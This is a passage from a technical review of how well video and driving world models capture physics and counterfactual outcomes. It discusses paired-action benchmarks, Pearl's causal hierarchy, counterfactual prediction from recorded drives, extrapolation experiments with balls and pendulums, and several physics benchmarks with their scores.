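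The published results allow a rough estimate of how many right outcomes were luck. The outcome was right in 712 pairs. In 9.8% of the 2,159 failures, or about 212, the judge's comments describe a difference in the wrong direction. If random differences are equally likely to go in the right or wrong direction, about 212 of the right outcomes could also be luck, and the models truly responded in about 17% of pairs instead of 25%. This correction may be too large, because some of the wrong directions may be consistent errors rather than random ones.

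A pair can also fail by chance. In 39% of the pairs that failed on adherence, the two videos already differed before the change. Cai and colleagues classify 90% of paired-physics failures as identical trajectories, but their example of this class describes robot arms that "move completely differently from the beginning". The 90% therefore overstates how often a model produced the same motion twice.

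Repeated sampling would separate three cases that look alike in a single pair of videos. If videos from the same prompt vary as much as videos from different prompts, and the average for each prompt is the same, the model does not respond to the change. If the averages differ in the right direction but too little, the model responds weakly. If they differ consistently in the wrong direction, the model has learned a false relation, and drawing more samples will not remove it.

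Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026), in *CRONOS*, used repeated sampling for the opposite question, whether a model stays stable when a change should not matter. They rendered objects that fall, collide or pass behind something, and varied the camera angle, the scene, the type of object or its colour. For each input they generated three videos, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes the starting noise). They divided the change in a video's quality scores after an intervention by the change that a new seed alone causes. A ratio above 1 means the intervention affects the scores more than a new seed does.

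Recolouring an object does not alter how it falls, but for MAGI-1 and CogVideoX 1.5 it changed video quality at least as much as a new seed did. Changing the camera angle, which also does not affect the physics, had a large effect on every model. These comparisons measure only video quality, so they cannot show whether an object landed in the right place.

### Giving both videos the same noise

Ma, Shi and Xu (2026), in *Twin Rollouts*, propose to remove the random difference at its source. They write each step of a world model as

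$$x_{k+1} = G_\theta(x_{\le k},\, a_k,\, \varepsilon_k)$$

where *x* is the video so far, *a* the action and ε all the random numbers the model uses in that step. If two videos share their past and every ε, and only the actions differ from some moment on, then any difference between them comes from the actions. Ma and colleagues also use a simulator to mark the parts of the scene that the new action can affect. Everything outside these parts should stay identical, and a change there is a fault of the model.

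The method has so far been demonstrated only in a small grid world, and two obstacles limit its use for driving. First, testers cannot control the noise inside a model that is available only as a commercial service, as five of the nine models in What-If World are. Second, when the ego car brakes, its camera moves differently and almost every pixel changes, so there is no unaffected part of the image to compare. Repeated sampling works in both situations because it needs only more videos and a way to measure them.

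Sharing the noise does not by itself keep the rest of the scene stable either. In the domino tests, Li and colleagues used the same seed for both videos in a pair, but when they removed one support from a scene, Cosmos3-Nano also added many unrelated balls.

### Prompts that leave room for interpretation

Generating more samples doesn't make an unclear prompt clearer, because every sample starts from the same words. "Gentle" and "hard" don't specify a rate of deceleration, and a photograph doesn't show how fast the ego car is moving, although the prompt describes its initial motion. The researchers did take care over the wording, rejecting about 37% of their drafts. In a final automatic check, 95.5% of the pairs differed in exactly one respect.

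Cai and colleagues also tested whether the models fail because they do not infer the consequence of an action. For Grok Imagine, they added the consequence to the prompt, for example that the gap to the car in front increases. The share of correct outcomes rose from 45.1% to 52.0%, and the paired average rose from 51.7% to 56.4%. Because the gains were small, they conclude that much of the difficulty lies in generating the change. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts with the consequence covered 17 of the 18 test categories, while the original scores covered all of them. Stating the consequence also does not make the action itself any clearer.

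Grok's results on two braking tests suggest that its accuracy depends on the phrasing or the set-up. When the prompts contrasted gentle with hard braking, it got 14 of 18 outcomes right. When they contrasted keeping a constant speed with braking sharply behind another car, it got none of 18 right. A model that could simulate braking in general should manage both. Cai and colleagues attribute such uneven results to models being familiar with some situations from their training data. Writing each prompt in several equivalent ways would show how much the results depend on wording.

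### When other drivers should react

Keeping everything else fixed can be unrealistic when the scene contains other drivers. In one What-If World test, the ego car either holds its speed or accelerates towards the car in front. The judge's instructions require all other vehicles to keep their original speeds in both videos. A real driver who sees a car approaching fast from behind might speed up or change lanes, but a world model that generated this reaction would lose points.

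*ReactDrive* (2026) treats other road users' reactions to the ego car as essential to a faithful simulation. In its example, the ego car moves to the right, which is safe only if the neighbouring car slows down to make room. Most models learn such reactions only indirectly, by predicting images, and this training doesn't directly check that the other car's behaviour fits the ego car's new action. *ReactDrive* therefore also trains on the states of the other road users.

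As Seo and colleagues point out, models that receive the recorded positions of other vehicles as input cannot show those vehicles reacting. Such models would therefore do well on a criterion that requires traffic to stay unchanged.

An intervention changes one cause and holds the others fixed, while the effects of that change can vary. Before the action starts, the other vehicles should have the same positions and speeds in both videos. Afterwards they may react, and a test has to accept a range of reactions because drivers differ. A parked van or a building should still not change.

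### One picture of a changed action

Many papers on driving models support their claims about physics with much weaker evidence than a paired benchmark. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained a driving model to predict future images as well as actions. In one recorded drive, the ego car keeps its speed. They gave the model a path in which the car slows down instead, and the surroundings passed more slowly in the generated frames. They write that this "confirms the model's grounded physical understanding".

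The figure shows only one paired comparison, which the researchers chose. CogVideoX, which ranked last in What-If World, got the outcome right in 2 of the 18 pairs that compare gentle with hard braking. Either of those two pairs would have made a convincing figure. To judge a model, a reader needs to know how many cases the researchers tried and how many came out right.

Even a high success rate would show only that the model can follow a commanded path, because the path in the input already contains the slower motion, as with the driving models in VehDyn. The example contains no change in grip and no other driver who has to react, and the researchers do not measure whether the car slows by the right amount.

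In a second example, the car turns right off the road, and Li and colleagues take the realistic off-road images as proof that the model has learned the geometry of the scene. They also show a failure, in which the model does not predict oncoming vehicles at a junction and the planner wrongly turns left. Single examples like these cannot show how often the model succeeds or fails. Their main evidence is how well the model plans its own driving, measured on thousands of frames, but better planning does not establish that the generated futures are right.

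*X-World* (2026) is a similar case to *DriveVLA-W0*. It shows smooth turns and lane changes that a model generated from the same first frame with different actions, and concludes that the model has learned a robust link between actions and their consequences. *CtrlWAM* includes a similar picture of a car that stops or accelerates in a fixed scene, but it also measures how far the motion in the videos deviates from the supplied commands. This error fell after the paper's additional training. The measurement covers the ego car's motion, but not whether other vehicles respond correctly.

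## Can a model say what would have happened in a recorded drive?

A paired test compares two generated futures, but after a near miss or a crash, developers want to know about the recorded event, for example whether the car would have stopped in time if it had braked earlier. Developers of driving world models often present them as able to answer such counterfactual questions. An experiment from August 2026 measured how well two of these models answer them, and a proof from November 2026 shows why more driving data would not be enough.

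### Seeing, doing and imagining in symbols

Pearl's theory represents a situation as a structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a model with observed variables, hidden variables with a probability distribution, and a function that calculates each observed variable from the others. For a car that brakes fully, the speed v and the stopping distance d are observed, the friction coefficient μ is hidden, and the function for d is v²/(2μg). An intervention, written do(v = 10) in Pearl's notation, replaces whatever normally determines the speed with the value 10 m/s.

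Suppose half of all roads are dry (μ = 0.8) and half are icy (μ = 0.2). Drivers slow down on ice, so 90% of the cars travelling at 10 m/s are on icy roads. One car brakes fully from 15 m/s and stops after 14 m. Three questions about a speed of 10 m/s each have a different answer.

| Question | In symbols | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing: how far do cars travel when they brake from 10 m/s? | $P(d \mid v=10)$ | 24 m on average |
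| Doing: how far would a car travel if we set its speed to 10 m/s? | $P(d \mid do(v=10))$ | 16 m on average |
| Imagining: how far would this car have travelled from 10 m/s? | $P(d_{v=10} \mid v=15,\ d=14)$ | 6.4 m |

Pearl's recipe for the third question has three steps:

1. **Abduction:** infer the hidden variables from what happened. A car that stops in 14 m from 15 m/s must be on a dry road, so μ = 0.8.
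2. **Action:** change the speed to 10 m/s.
3. **Prediction:** calculate the outcome with the inferred grip, which gives 6.4 m.

The second question skips abduction, so its answer averages over dry and icy roads.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data of one kind almost always leave questions of the next kind open, so even experiments cannot in general settle questions of the third kind. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's scheme, gives the example of a drug trial, where researchers cannot go back and see how the same patients would have fared without the drug. The note adds that civil courts face this kind of question when deciding whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's action. A court or an insurer might ask the same about a car crash.

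### A new action without the recording

*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) collects developers' claims about counterfactual prediction. Vista's developers wrote of a "counterfactual reasoning ability", and Drive-WM's developers said their driving model could generate counterfactual events. Waymo shows a recorded drive along its original route and along a completely new one, under the heading "Counterfactual driving".

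In the usual procedure, the model receives the start of the recording, called the history H, and a new action a′. It does not receive F⁺, the rest of the recording. Zhang and colleagues describe the procedure as an average over all the worlds *w* that fit the history:

$$P_{\text{direct}}(Y) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid H)\; P(Y \mid w, a')$$

Here Y is the video that follows, and *w* includes everything the history leaves open, such as whether a car will pull out of a side street. The counterfactual question uses the rest of the recording to narrow down these worlds:

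$$P_{\text{counterfactual}}(Y) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid H, F^+)\; P(Y \mid w, a')$$

The two formulas differ only in the first factor, the probability of each world. Suppose a car is waiting in a side street, cars in this position pull out 20% of the time, and this one pulled out in the recording. If its driver would not have reacted to the new action, a counterfactual video has to show the car pulling out. A perfect model that is given only the history and the new action will show this in 20% of its videos. The other 80% are also correct predictions from that input.

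*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a paper on robot manipulation, shows that a model's prediction for an action equals the effect of imposing that action if two conditions hold. The recorded history must contain everything that influenced the choice of action, and the data must include the action in similar situations. Recordings of human driving often fail the first condition. A driver who feels the road become slippery may brake gently, and a model trained on the camera footage alone will associate gentle braking with long stopping distances without any record that the road was slippery.

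Other projects use the word "counterfactual" even more loosely. *RISE* (2026) describes CounterDrive, a collection of ten-second driving clips. A video generator makes each clip from one frame of a real drive and a description of an incident, but is not given the rest of the drive. The clips can provide training data for dangerous situations, but the incidents are invented. *CG-World* (2026), a dataset and protocol for world models, reserves the label "strict counterfactual" for a future that starts from a fully recorded one and keeps its hidden circumstances fixed.

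### Three runs of the same world

Real traffic never shows what would have happened under another action, so Zhang and colleagues used CARLA. They created 186 cases from 72 starting arrangements in three towns. In each case, another vehicle pulls out of a side street, cuts in ahead of the ego car or brakes ahead of it. Every run lasts 2.5 seconds, and its first 1.5 seconds form the shared history. The researchers ran each case three times:

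- as recorded, with the original ego action and the event
- with a new ego action and the event, which gives the true counterfactual, P
- with the new ego action but no event, which gives a reference, U

In the third run, the other vehicle is still there. It stays in the side street, keeps its lane or keeps its speed.

A neural network, DINOv2, turns each frame into a list of features. Let s(A, B) be the average cosine similarity between the frames of videos A and B. A generated video Ŷ then gets a preference Δ for the run with the event over the run without it, and the recovered fraction rescales this preference:

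$$\Delta(\hat Y) = s(\hat Y, P) - s(\hat Y, U), \qquad \mathrm{Rec}(\hat Y) = \frac{\Delta(\hat Y) - \Delta(U)}{\Delta(P) - \Delta(U)}$$

The score is 1 for a video identical to the true counterfactual and 0 for one identical to the run without the event. A video that resembles both equally gets 0.5, even if it resembles neither closely. A score of 0.38 means the video looks more like the run without the event, not that it contains 38% of the event.

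Zhang and colleagues compared the usual procedure, which they call direct prediction, with one that also uses the rest of the recording:

1. A depth network estimates how far away every pixel in the recording is, which turns the frames into coloured points in three dimensions.
2. Software moves the camera to the new path and draws the points from there. The car that pulled out appears where the new camera would have seen it.
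3. The world model fills the areas that the recording never showed.
4. The software pastes the reliable pixels from the recording back over the result and blends the edges.

The world models, Vista and DrivingWorld, are the same in both procedures and receive no further training. The table shows the average recovered fractions.

| Event | Vista, direct | Vista, with recording | DrivingWorld, direct | DrivingWorld, with recording |
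|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car pulls out of a side street | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| A car cuts in | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| The car in front brakes | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All cases | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

The side-street cases are the cleanest test because the history contains no sign of the event. The cases where the car in front brakes are the least informative. If the ego car accelerates, the car in front grows larger in the picture whether or not it brakes, so the runs with and without the event look alike.

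### What the missing car shows

The low scores for direct prediction are weak evidence that the models get physics wrong. In the side-street example, a perfect model would show the car pulling out in 20% of its videos and score about 0.2, lower than either real model. The benchmark contains only cases in which the event happened, so a model loses points whenever it reasonably predicts that the event did not happen. The problem is testing a model on a particular drive without giving it information about how that drive went.

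In one published example where a car in front cuts in, DrivingWorld leaves the car in its original lane, which is a possible future, but Vista removes it altogether, which is a physical fault. To test how well a model handles interventions, a tester could start many simulated drives from the same history and check whether cars pull out as often in the model's videos as in the simulator.

The improvement to 0.70 and 0.67 is also weak evidence about the world models, because most of it comes from the copied pixels. Zhang and colleagues got scores of 0.68 for Vista and 0.67 for DrivingWorld just by pasting the points from the recording over the direct prediction. DrivingWorld's own processing then lowered its score to 0.52, and the final pasting step restored it. The world models mainly made the pictures more coherent. Vista's visual distance from the true counterfactual, where lower is better,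 was 0.423 with direct prediction, 0.195 with pasting alone and 0.169 with the full procedure.

The researchers tested whether the method needs the correct recording by giving a simpler version of it the wrong frames. With frames from half a second earlier, Vista's score fell from 0.66 to 0.40, close to that of direct prediction. But frames from a different case with the same kind of event still gave a score of 0.62, although their visual distance from the true counterfactual more than doubled, from 0.225 to 0.564. The recovered fraction therefore mostly measures whether some car does the right sort of thing, and it hardly distinguishes the car in this recording from another one.

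Two features of the set-up may have lowered the direct scores further. Both models learned from real footage, which looks different from CARLA's images. The new actions are also physically impossible for most cars. The new path multiplies the distance the ego car covers per frame by 1.6, 0.4 or 0, and the change happens from one frame to the next. At ten frames a second, a factor of 0.4 would slow a car from 10 m/s to 4 m/s in about a tenth of a second, a deceleration of about 60 m/s², which is more than seven times the limit on dry asphalt. This does not invalidate the comparison, since the benchmark tests whether the event is preserved when the viewpoint changes, but the benchmark cannot test whether a model brakes correctly.

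### When the other driver would have reacted

The benchmark also leaves out how other road users react to the ego car. All other vehicles follow fixed scripts, so they move the same way in the true counterfactual as in the recording. Zhang and colleagues limit the comparison to one second because drivers need about that long to perceive a change and respond. Over longer periods, copying the recording becomes wrong. For example, if slowing the ego car would have made a pedestrian stop, the copied pixels would still show the pedestrian walking.

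*ReactDrive* has the opposite strength. It estimates the future positions and speeds of other road users from the history and the new ego action, then generates a video that fits them. On nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives, its average position error for other road users was 0.73 m, against 0.98 m for Cosmos3. But the model does not use the rest of the recording, so it cannot account for a particular driver having been in a hurry. It also learned from recordings in which each driver reacted to the action the ego car actually took. The position error is based on those reactions too, so it does not directly measure how well the model predicts reactions to actions the car did not take.

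A benchmark that tests a model's reactions to several actions needs simulated futures. *BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) provides 606 decision points in CARLA, each with 13 simulated futures: the expert driver's own and 12 in which the car braked, accelerated or steered left or right for 2.5 seconds. Because CARLA replays each route from the beginning instead of restoring a saved state, small differences can arise before the decision. The researchers discarded runs that differed too much and call the rest "matched" rather than exact counterfactuals.

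Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a video that the world model generated itself. The computer has stored all the random numbers used to generate that video, so nobody has to infer them and abduction is exact. The result shows what the model would have generated under another action, but not whether the real world would have behaved the same way. The November proof shows why training cannot settle that question.

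### Why factual data cannot answer the question

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) considers a model that learns from factual transitions, each consisting of a starting state, the action taken and the result. Even an unlimited number of these transitions does not determine what would have happened under a different action, because no transition shows the results of two actions under the same hidden conditions.

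Two worlds can produce indistinguishable training data but differ in what would have happened under another action. Let U be a hidden number, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In both worlds, action *a* gives the result U. Action *a′* gives U in the first world and 1 − U in the second. In either world, both actions give results spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a model trained on either learns the same thing. But if someone takes action *a* and gets 0.9, the result under *a′* would have been 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second.

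The same ambiguity can arise in traffic. Suppose a waiting car pulls out in half of the drives where the ego car keeps its speed and in half of those where it slows down. Perhaps the same impatient drivers pull out either way, or perhaps some go only when the ego car slows down and others only when it doesn't. The recorded rate is 50% for both actions in either case, so we can't tell from the recordings whether a driver who pulled out would also have done so under the other action.

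The proof also shows that a generative model cannot solve this by inferring the random noise behind the recorded result and reusing it for the new action. One can relabel the noise separately for each action, for example by swapping high and low values under a′ only. This changes the counterfactual answers but leaves every prediction about factual data the same, so a better score on driving data gives no reason to prefer one labelling to another.

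Yang and colleagues conclude that, for planning, factual data can show how much better one action is than another on average, but not how often changing the action would make things worse in the same situation.

An answer therefore needs an additional assumption about what stays the same when the action changes. Zhang and colleagues assume that the other vehicles move exactly as they did in the recording. With this assumption and the measured distances, the recorded pixels determine much of the new view. Giving a model the rest of the recording would not be enough without such an assumption.

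### A correction when forces add up

For many physical systems, *Counterfactual World Models* proposes a simpler assumption: the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces. A crosswind pushes a car sideways by about the same amount whether the driver steers slightly left or goes straight. The recorded result then already contains the effect of the wind, and the model only has to add the effect of changing the action:

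$$\hat y = y + \big[\,m(a') - m(a)\,\big]$$

*y* is the recorded result, *a* the action taken, a′ the alternative and ŷ the estimated result of the alternative. *m* is the model's average prediction for an action from the same starting state. Suppose a model predicts that a car will stay in the middle of its lane if it steers straight and move 0.5 m left if it steers left. In the recording, the car steered straight and ended up 0.2 m right of the middle because of a gust. According to the formula, it would have ended up 0.3 m left of the middle if it had steered left.

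The formula is exact if the two effects add. But a car that steers left soon reaches a slightly different place, where the wind may push it differently. The effects therefore influence each other, but only through changes in position and speed that build up over time. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that the part of the disturbance's effect that the formula misses shrinks with the square of the duration, so halving a sufficiently short duration cuts the missing share to about a quarter. Without further assumptions or paired data, no other method can guarantee that it shrinks faster.

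The experiments used simulators in which a hidden disturbance, such as an offset in a motor's target position, affected each movement. An ordinary world model learned from 8,000 episodes per simulator. Predictions were scored by R², the share of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes that they explain. On four simulators (a robot hand, a ball-and-cup toy, a robot arm and a moving container of liquid), the correction raised R² from 38–46% to 86–96%. A predictor that knew the simulator's physics perfectly but not the recorded outcome reached only 49–51%, because it had to average over the disturbances. Copying the recorded outcome explained 7–44%, so the model's part of the formula also matters.

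These are robot tasks, and most of their movements stay well within the assumptions. One of the seven simulators was a racetrack, but the researchers used it only for diagnosis and left it out of the main comparison. The best results also come from physical quantities, such as positions and angles, that a separate network extracts from the images.

The last point seriously limits driving world models that generate video. In a test with a simulated boat, the researchers applied the formula directly to pixels. It left a dark imprint at one position and a blurred copy at another instead of moving the boat. The result was far worse than a prediction that ignored the recorded outcome.

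### At the limit of tyre grip

On a road, wind, a slope or a slight pull in the steering acts almost like a separate force, but grip does not. *Counterfactual World Models* lists braking on ice among the cases that break the assumption, because ice scales the effect of the brakes instead of adding a force.

The earlier mix of dry and icy roads shows how badly the correction can then go wrong. A car on ice brakes fully from 15 m/s. After one second, it still travels at 13.0 m/s. A model that averages over dry and icy roads predicts 10.1 m/s. Now we ask how fast the car would have been after gentle braking at 1.5 m/s². Both surfaces provide enough grip for that, so the true answer is 13.5 m/s, and the model predicts it correctly. The correction, however, gives

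13.0 + 13.5 − 10.1 = 16.4 m/s,

which means that the car would have sped up while braking. The formula treats the missing deceleration as if something had pushed the car forward, and it keeps the push when the driver brakes gently.

The experiments show the same kind of failure. When the disturbance scaled the command to the robot hand instead of adding to it, the correction in the model's image features had an R² of 6–11%, compared with 41–42% for the uncorrected model. Contacts also break the assumption. In a task where a robot pushes a block, a small disturbance can determine whether the two touch, and the correction made predictions of the block's speed worse even with a perfect model. Similarly, a small disturbance can determine whether two cars collide or whether a driver yields or goes.

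The friction limit can be used to work out the result of an alternative action from the recorded one, but only if the recording shows how much grip the road had. A car that brakes fully and slides to a stop shows this, and the calculation at the start of this section then works. A car that brakes gently at 1.5 m/s² shows only that μ is at least 0.15. On that road, stopping from 15 m/s under full braking could have taken 14 m on dry asphalt or up to 75 m on the slipperiest surface that fits the recording. Unless the images or another sensor identify the surface, the recording supports only that range.

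## Has a video model learned physical laws or familiar cases?

The formula v²/(2μg) gives a car's shortest stopping distance at any speed. A video model that had learned this relation from stops at up to 15 m/s could also generate a correct stop from 30 m/s. A model that had only learned what stops look like would instead generate something close to a stop from its training data. At speeds the training data cover, the two models can produce identical videos. Researchers disagree about which description fits today's video models better.

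### The argument for laws and the argument for cases

The argument that video models learn physical laws is based on their training task. To continue a video correctly, a model must predict that a dropped cup falls and that a rolling ball keeps its direction until something deflects it, so a good enough predictor must represent whatever governs these events. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) set out this position and the opposing one before testing them. They compare video models with language models, which pick up grammar by predicting the next word.

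The training objective supports the argument up to a point. As Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, point out, the usual objective has its minimum (in simplified form) where the model outputs

$$f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid x\,]$$

Here *x* is everything the model receives and *y* is the continuation it should produce. The right-hand side is the average of all continuations that fit the input. If the input determines what happens next, only one continuation fits, and the best possible model generates the physically correct motion.

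A video model may learn familiar cases rather than physical laws because the training objective constrains it only on inputs that occur in training. Suppose the training data show cars braking fully on dry asphalt from speeds up to 15 m/s. One model computes the stopping distance as v²/(2μg), and another copies it from the most similar recorded stop. With enough recordings, both have almost no training error. For a stop from 30 m/s, the first model gives 57 m and the second 14 m, and nothing in the training objective favours the first.

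Sceptics add that a model trained on recordings never gets to try an action and watch the result, so it has little to help it separate causes from coincidences. It can also look realistic by reproducing common patterns or following the text prompt. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes that an apple may fall in a generated video simply because the prompt mentioned the fall. The survey *World Models* treats as an open question whether recorded video is enough or a model also has to act in its environment.

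### Balls outside the training range

Most of this debate refers to an experiment by Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), reported in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They simulated videos of plain coloured balls in two dimensions: one ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, and one ball falling after a horizontal push. They then trained video diffusion models from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million clips. Each model received the first three frames, enough to determine the speed, and generated the rest.

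Within the range of sizes and speeds used in training, prediction was almost perfect. For the rolling ball, the error in speed fell from 0.022 with the smallest model and dataset to 0.012 with the largest of each, against a measurement floor of 0.010. Outside that range, the largest model and dataset gave an error of 0.427. More data did not reliably help there: a mid-sized model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A model with 456 million parameters also did no better outside the range than smaller ones.

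Scaling did help with new combinations of familiar things. In a second simulator, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as bars and jars, which fell and collided, giving 70 possible combinations. Kang and colleagues trained on 6, 30 or 60 of them and tested on 10 others. People judged 67% of the resulting videos physically abnormal after training on 6 combinations, 18% after 30 and 10% after 60. Kang and colleagues credit the greater variety, although the number of clips also rose from 600,000 to 6 million. In another of their experiments, filling part of a gap in the training speeds improved predictions without adding any clips, which supports their explanation.

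A model trained only on balls moving at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0 sped up slower balls towards that range. When the training data also included mirrored clips, in which balls rolled the other way, the model sometimes made a slow ball turn round. Kang and colleagues call this behaviour "case-based", meaning that the model imitates the closest training example.

The meaning of "closest" is less clear. A ball rolling right at speed 1.0 differs in velocity by 1.5 from the slowest ball rolling right in the training data and by 3.5 from the slowest one rolling left, so the mirrored clips are not the closest match by velocity. The explanation needs another measure of similarity, perhaps how the three input frames look.

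In a further test, the training data contained only red balls and blue squares. Across 1,400 tests, the model always turned red squares into balls and blue balls into squares. Such comparisons suggest that the models match cases by colour first, then by size, velocity and shape. Larger models trained on real video behave similarly. When Motamed and colleagues gave the model Lumiere a video of a red pool table, it immediately turned the table green, the more common colour.

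A collision between two balls can be plotted as a point on a plane, with one ball's starting speed on each axis. Kang and colleagues cut square holes out of the region that the training data covered. The error inside a hole surrounded by training data was about as small as in the training region, but it was large beyond the outer edge of the data. So these models can fill gaps between training cases, which is more than copying, but they fail outside the range those cases cover.

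### A lamp in an earthquake

In November 2026, Li and colleagues found much better results outside the training range. They fine-tuned six existing large video models on 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling that shakes in an earthquake, with no physics term in the training objective. Each model received the first frame and the motion of the ceiling, and had to generate the lamp's swing.

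The tests separate effects of decreasing size. For small swings, a lamp behaves like a simple oscillator with a resonance. Because the rod is rigid, the lamp also rises slightly at each end of its swing. Finally, wide swings take longer than narrow ones:

$$T(\theta_0) \approx T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16}\right)$$

T_n is the period of a very small swing and θ₀ is the largest angle, in radians. The exact period grows by 7.1% as the largest angle increases from 10° to 60°. A model that had learned only the simple oscillator would show no growth. In the training clips, the departure from the simple oscillator accounts for 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement, so a model could fit the clips almost as well without learning it.

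All six models reproduced the resonance, and five also reproduced the rise and the longer period of wide swings when given two seconds of earlier motion. The lamps in training had effective lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 m. When Li and colleagues tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 m, the swings from three models always had the timing of a lamp outside the training range, on the correct side. A model that copied the nearest training case would have stayed within the range. The median error of the best model, Wan, was at most 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths were 14–17% away.

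A control experiment suggests that earlier training on large amounts of video helps explain why these models succeeded where Kang and colleagues' failed, although the scenes also differed. Li and colleagues trained two models on the same lamp clips without that earlier training. These two models fitted the clips better, with about half of Wan's error, but they lost the lamp's shape when they started from a single frame at a wide angle. In a scene with three lamps, they merged everything into one lamp in the centre, where the lamp had been in every training clip.

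The result does not settle the debate, because Wan's original training video probably included swings, chandeliers and playground equipment of many sizes. A 1.76 m lamp lies outside the 5,206 clips but perhaps not outside the original video. However, none of the six models produced a normal swing before the further training, so they did not simply reproduce a memorized lamp.

How a model generates video may also matter. *Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a compact internal state changes over time. On five tasks built with Kang and colleagues' simulator, it extrapolated far better than a standard video diffusion model and was smaller and faster. The diffusion model was the smallest size Kang and colleagues had used, but their larger models had done no better outside the training range.

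Testing finished models this way is harder, because nobody outside the company knows exactly what their training data contained and because many outputs cannot be measured. *PhysWeep* (2026) varied physical parameters to test whether generators fall back on familiar values. The generator LTX-Video made 110 attempts at a pendulum whose frequency lay outside the chosen range, and only one passed the checks for measurement. Clips without a usable swing are not evidence that the model learned either the physical law or familiar cases.

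### When the model has the law but starts from the wrong state

One of Li and colleagues' results suggests caution in interpreting failures. When the lamp started at rest at 60°, it stayed there in the HunyuanVideo model's clips, as if there were no gravity. When the model was given two seconds of a true swing ending in the same pose, it swung the lamp correctly, including the longer period. A pendulum's future depends on both its position and its velocity, but a single frame shows only position. From one frame, the model therefore has to infer that the lamp is at rest, in a pose where it never rested during training.

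Similarly, in driving tests that start from one image, a wrong stopping distance might come from a wrong starting speed rather than a wrong relation between speed and distance.

A model that generates video in pieces also has to pass the state from each piece to the next. Li and colleagues had each model generate 12 seconds in six pieces, with the previous two seconds of its own video as input. When they replaced that input with true frames, the sideways error over the next two seconds fell by 61–76%, so most of the error in the later pieces came from the earlier ones.

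*Apple-π* (2026) runs a similar test with chains of events governed by different laws in turn, such as an object that slides down a slope and then flies through the air. The object's speed at the end of the slope is its starting speed in flight. A skid that ends in a crash has the same structure, since the speed left after braking determines the impact. The benchmark contains 400 videos from classical mechanics. Masses, speeds and angles are written on the first frame, and a model has to read them, pick the right equation and generate the motion. Scores run from 0 to 1.

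The best of five video generators, Seedance 2.0, averaged 0.473 over all parts but only 0.315 for generating the motion. It scored 0.389 on the chains, against 0.450 to 0.510 on the groups of tasks that test one law. The researchers conclude that models struggle to carry a state from one law to the next. The gap alone does not show this, because an error in either part of a chain also spoils it. Supplying the correct state at the transition, as Li and colleagues did with true frames, would show whether the second part then succeeds. The gap was also not universal, as VBVR-Wan2.2, a model with extra training on video reasoning, scored higher on the chains (0.387) than on the gravity tasks (0.347).

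Choosing the right law turned out to be a separate skill from following it. GPT Image 2, an image model that generated key frames instead of video, scored 0.824 for selecting and filling in the equation but 0.406 for showing the motion. VBVR-Wan2.2 scored 0.923 for reading the quantities and 0.001 for the equations, but its motion score of 0.201 was the second best among the video generators.

### General physics benchmarks

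To build the Physics-IQ benchmark, Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 scenes, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, twice each from three angles. A model receives up to three seconds of a video and generates the next five. Software marks the pixels where something moves and measures how much the marked areas in the real and generated videos overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two real takes of the same scene score only 0.678, because small differences, such as in how a domino is pushed, change the outcome. The overall score combines this measure with three others and is scaled so that a second real take gets 100.

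The best of eight models in January 2025, VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored 10.0, although its videos were the hardest for an AI judge to tell from real ones. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics scores. With only eight models, a correlation had to exceed about 0.7 to be significant, so they could have missed a moderate one. These scores are for models from 2024, not current ones.

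Scoring a video by its similarity to a recording also lowers the score for faults that have little to do with physics, such as Sora's frequent cuts to another camera angle. PhyWorldBench (2026), a set of 700 cases for text-to-video models, does not need a matching recording, but it also lacks objective physical measurements, according to the comparison in *Apple-π*.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, replaced the recording with measurements. Each of their 40 tasks tests a relation in which unknown scales cancel. A ball thrown at 45°, for example, should rise to a quarter of the distance it covers before it lands, whatever the size of a pixel in metres. Software tracks the objects, measures the relation and converts the error into a physics score P between 0 and 100. An AI judge gives a second score, C, for whether the objects stay recognisable and the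 event is visible. The total for a video is

$$S = 0.15\,C + 0.85\,P$$

If C is below 80, the second term drops out. Eight models generated four videos per task, for a total of 1,280. Seedance 2.5 had the highest average score, 57.76, followed by MiniMax-H3 with 54.89. The other six scored between 18.8 and 42.5. As a check, Gao and colleagues measured 480 simple animations built to obey the laws, which averaged 97.5 for physics. The animations are cleaner than generated video, so the measurement error on generated video is probably somewhat larger.

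The table shows tasks with some bearing on driving, and one on liquids for comparison.

| Task | Best score | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Water level in connected vessels | 99.0 | 96.5 |
| Sliding that does not depend on mass | 98.5 | 62.7 |
| A rolling sphere whose rotation matches its speed | 75.6 | 36.0 |
| Free fall | 34.5 | 26.6 |
| Up a rough slope and back down | 28.8 | 14.9 |
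| Collision of two equal masses | 26.1 | 15.2 |

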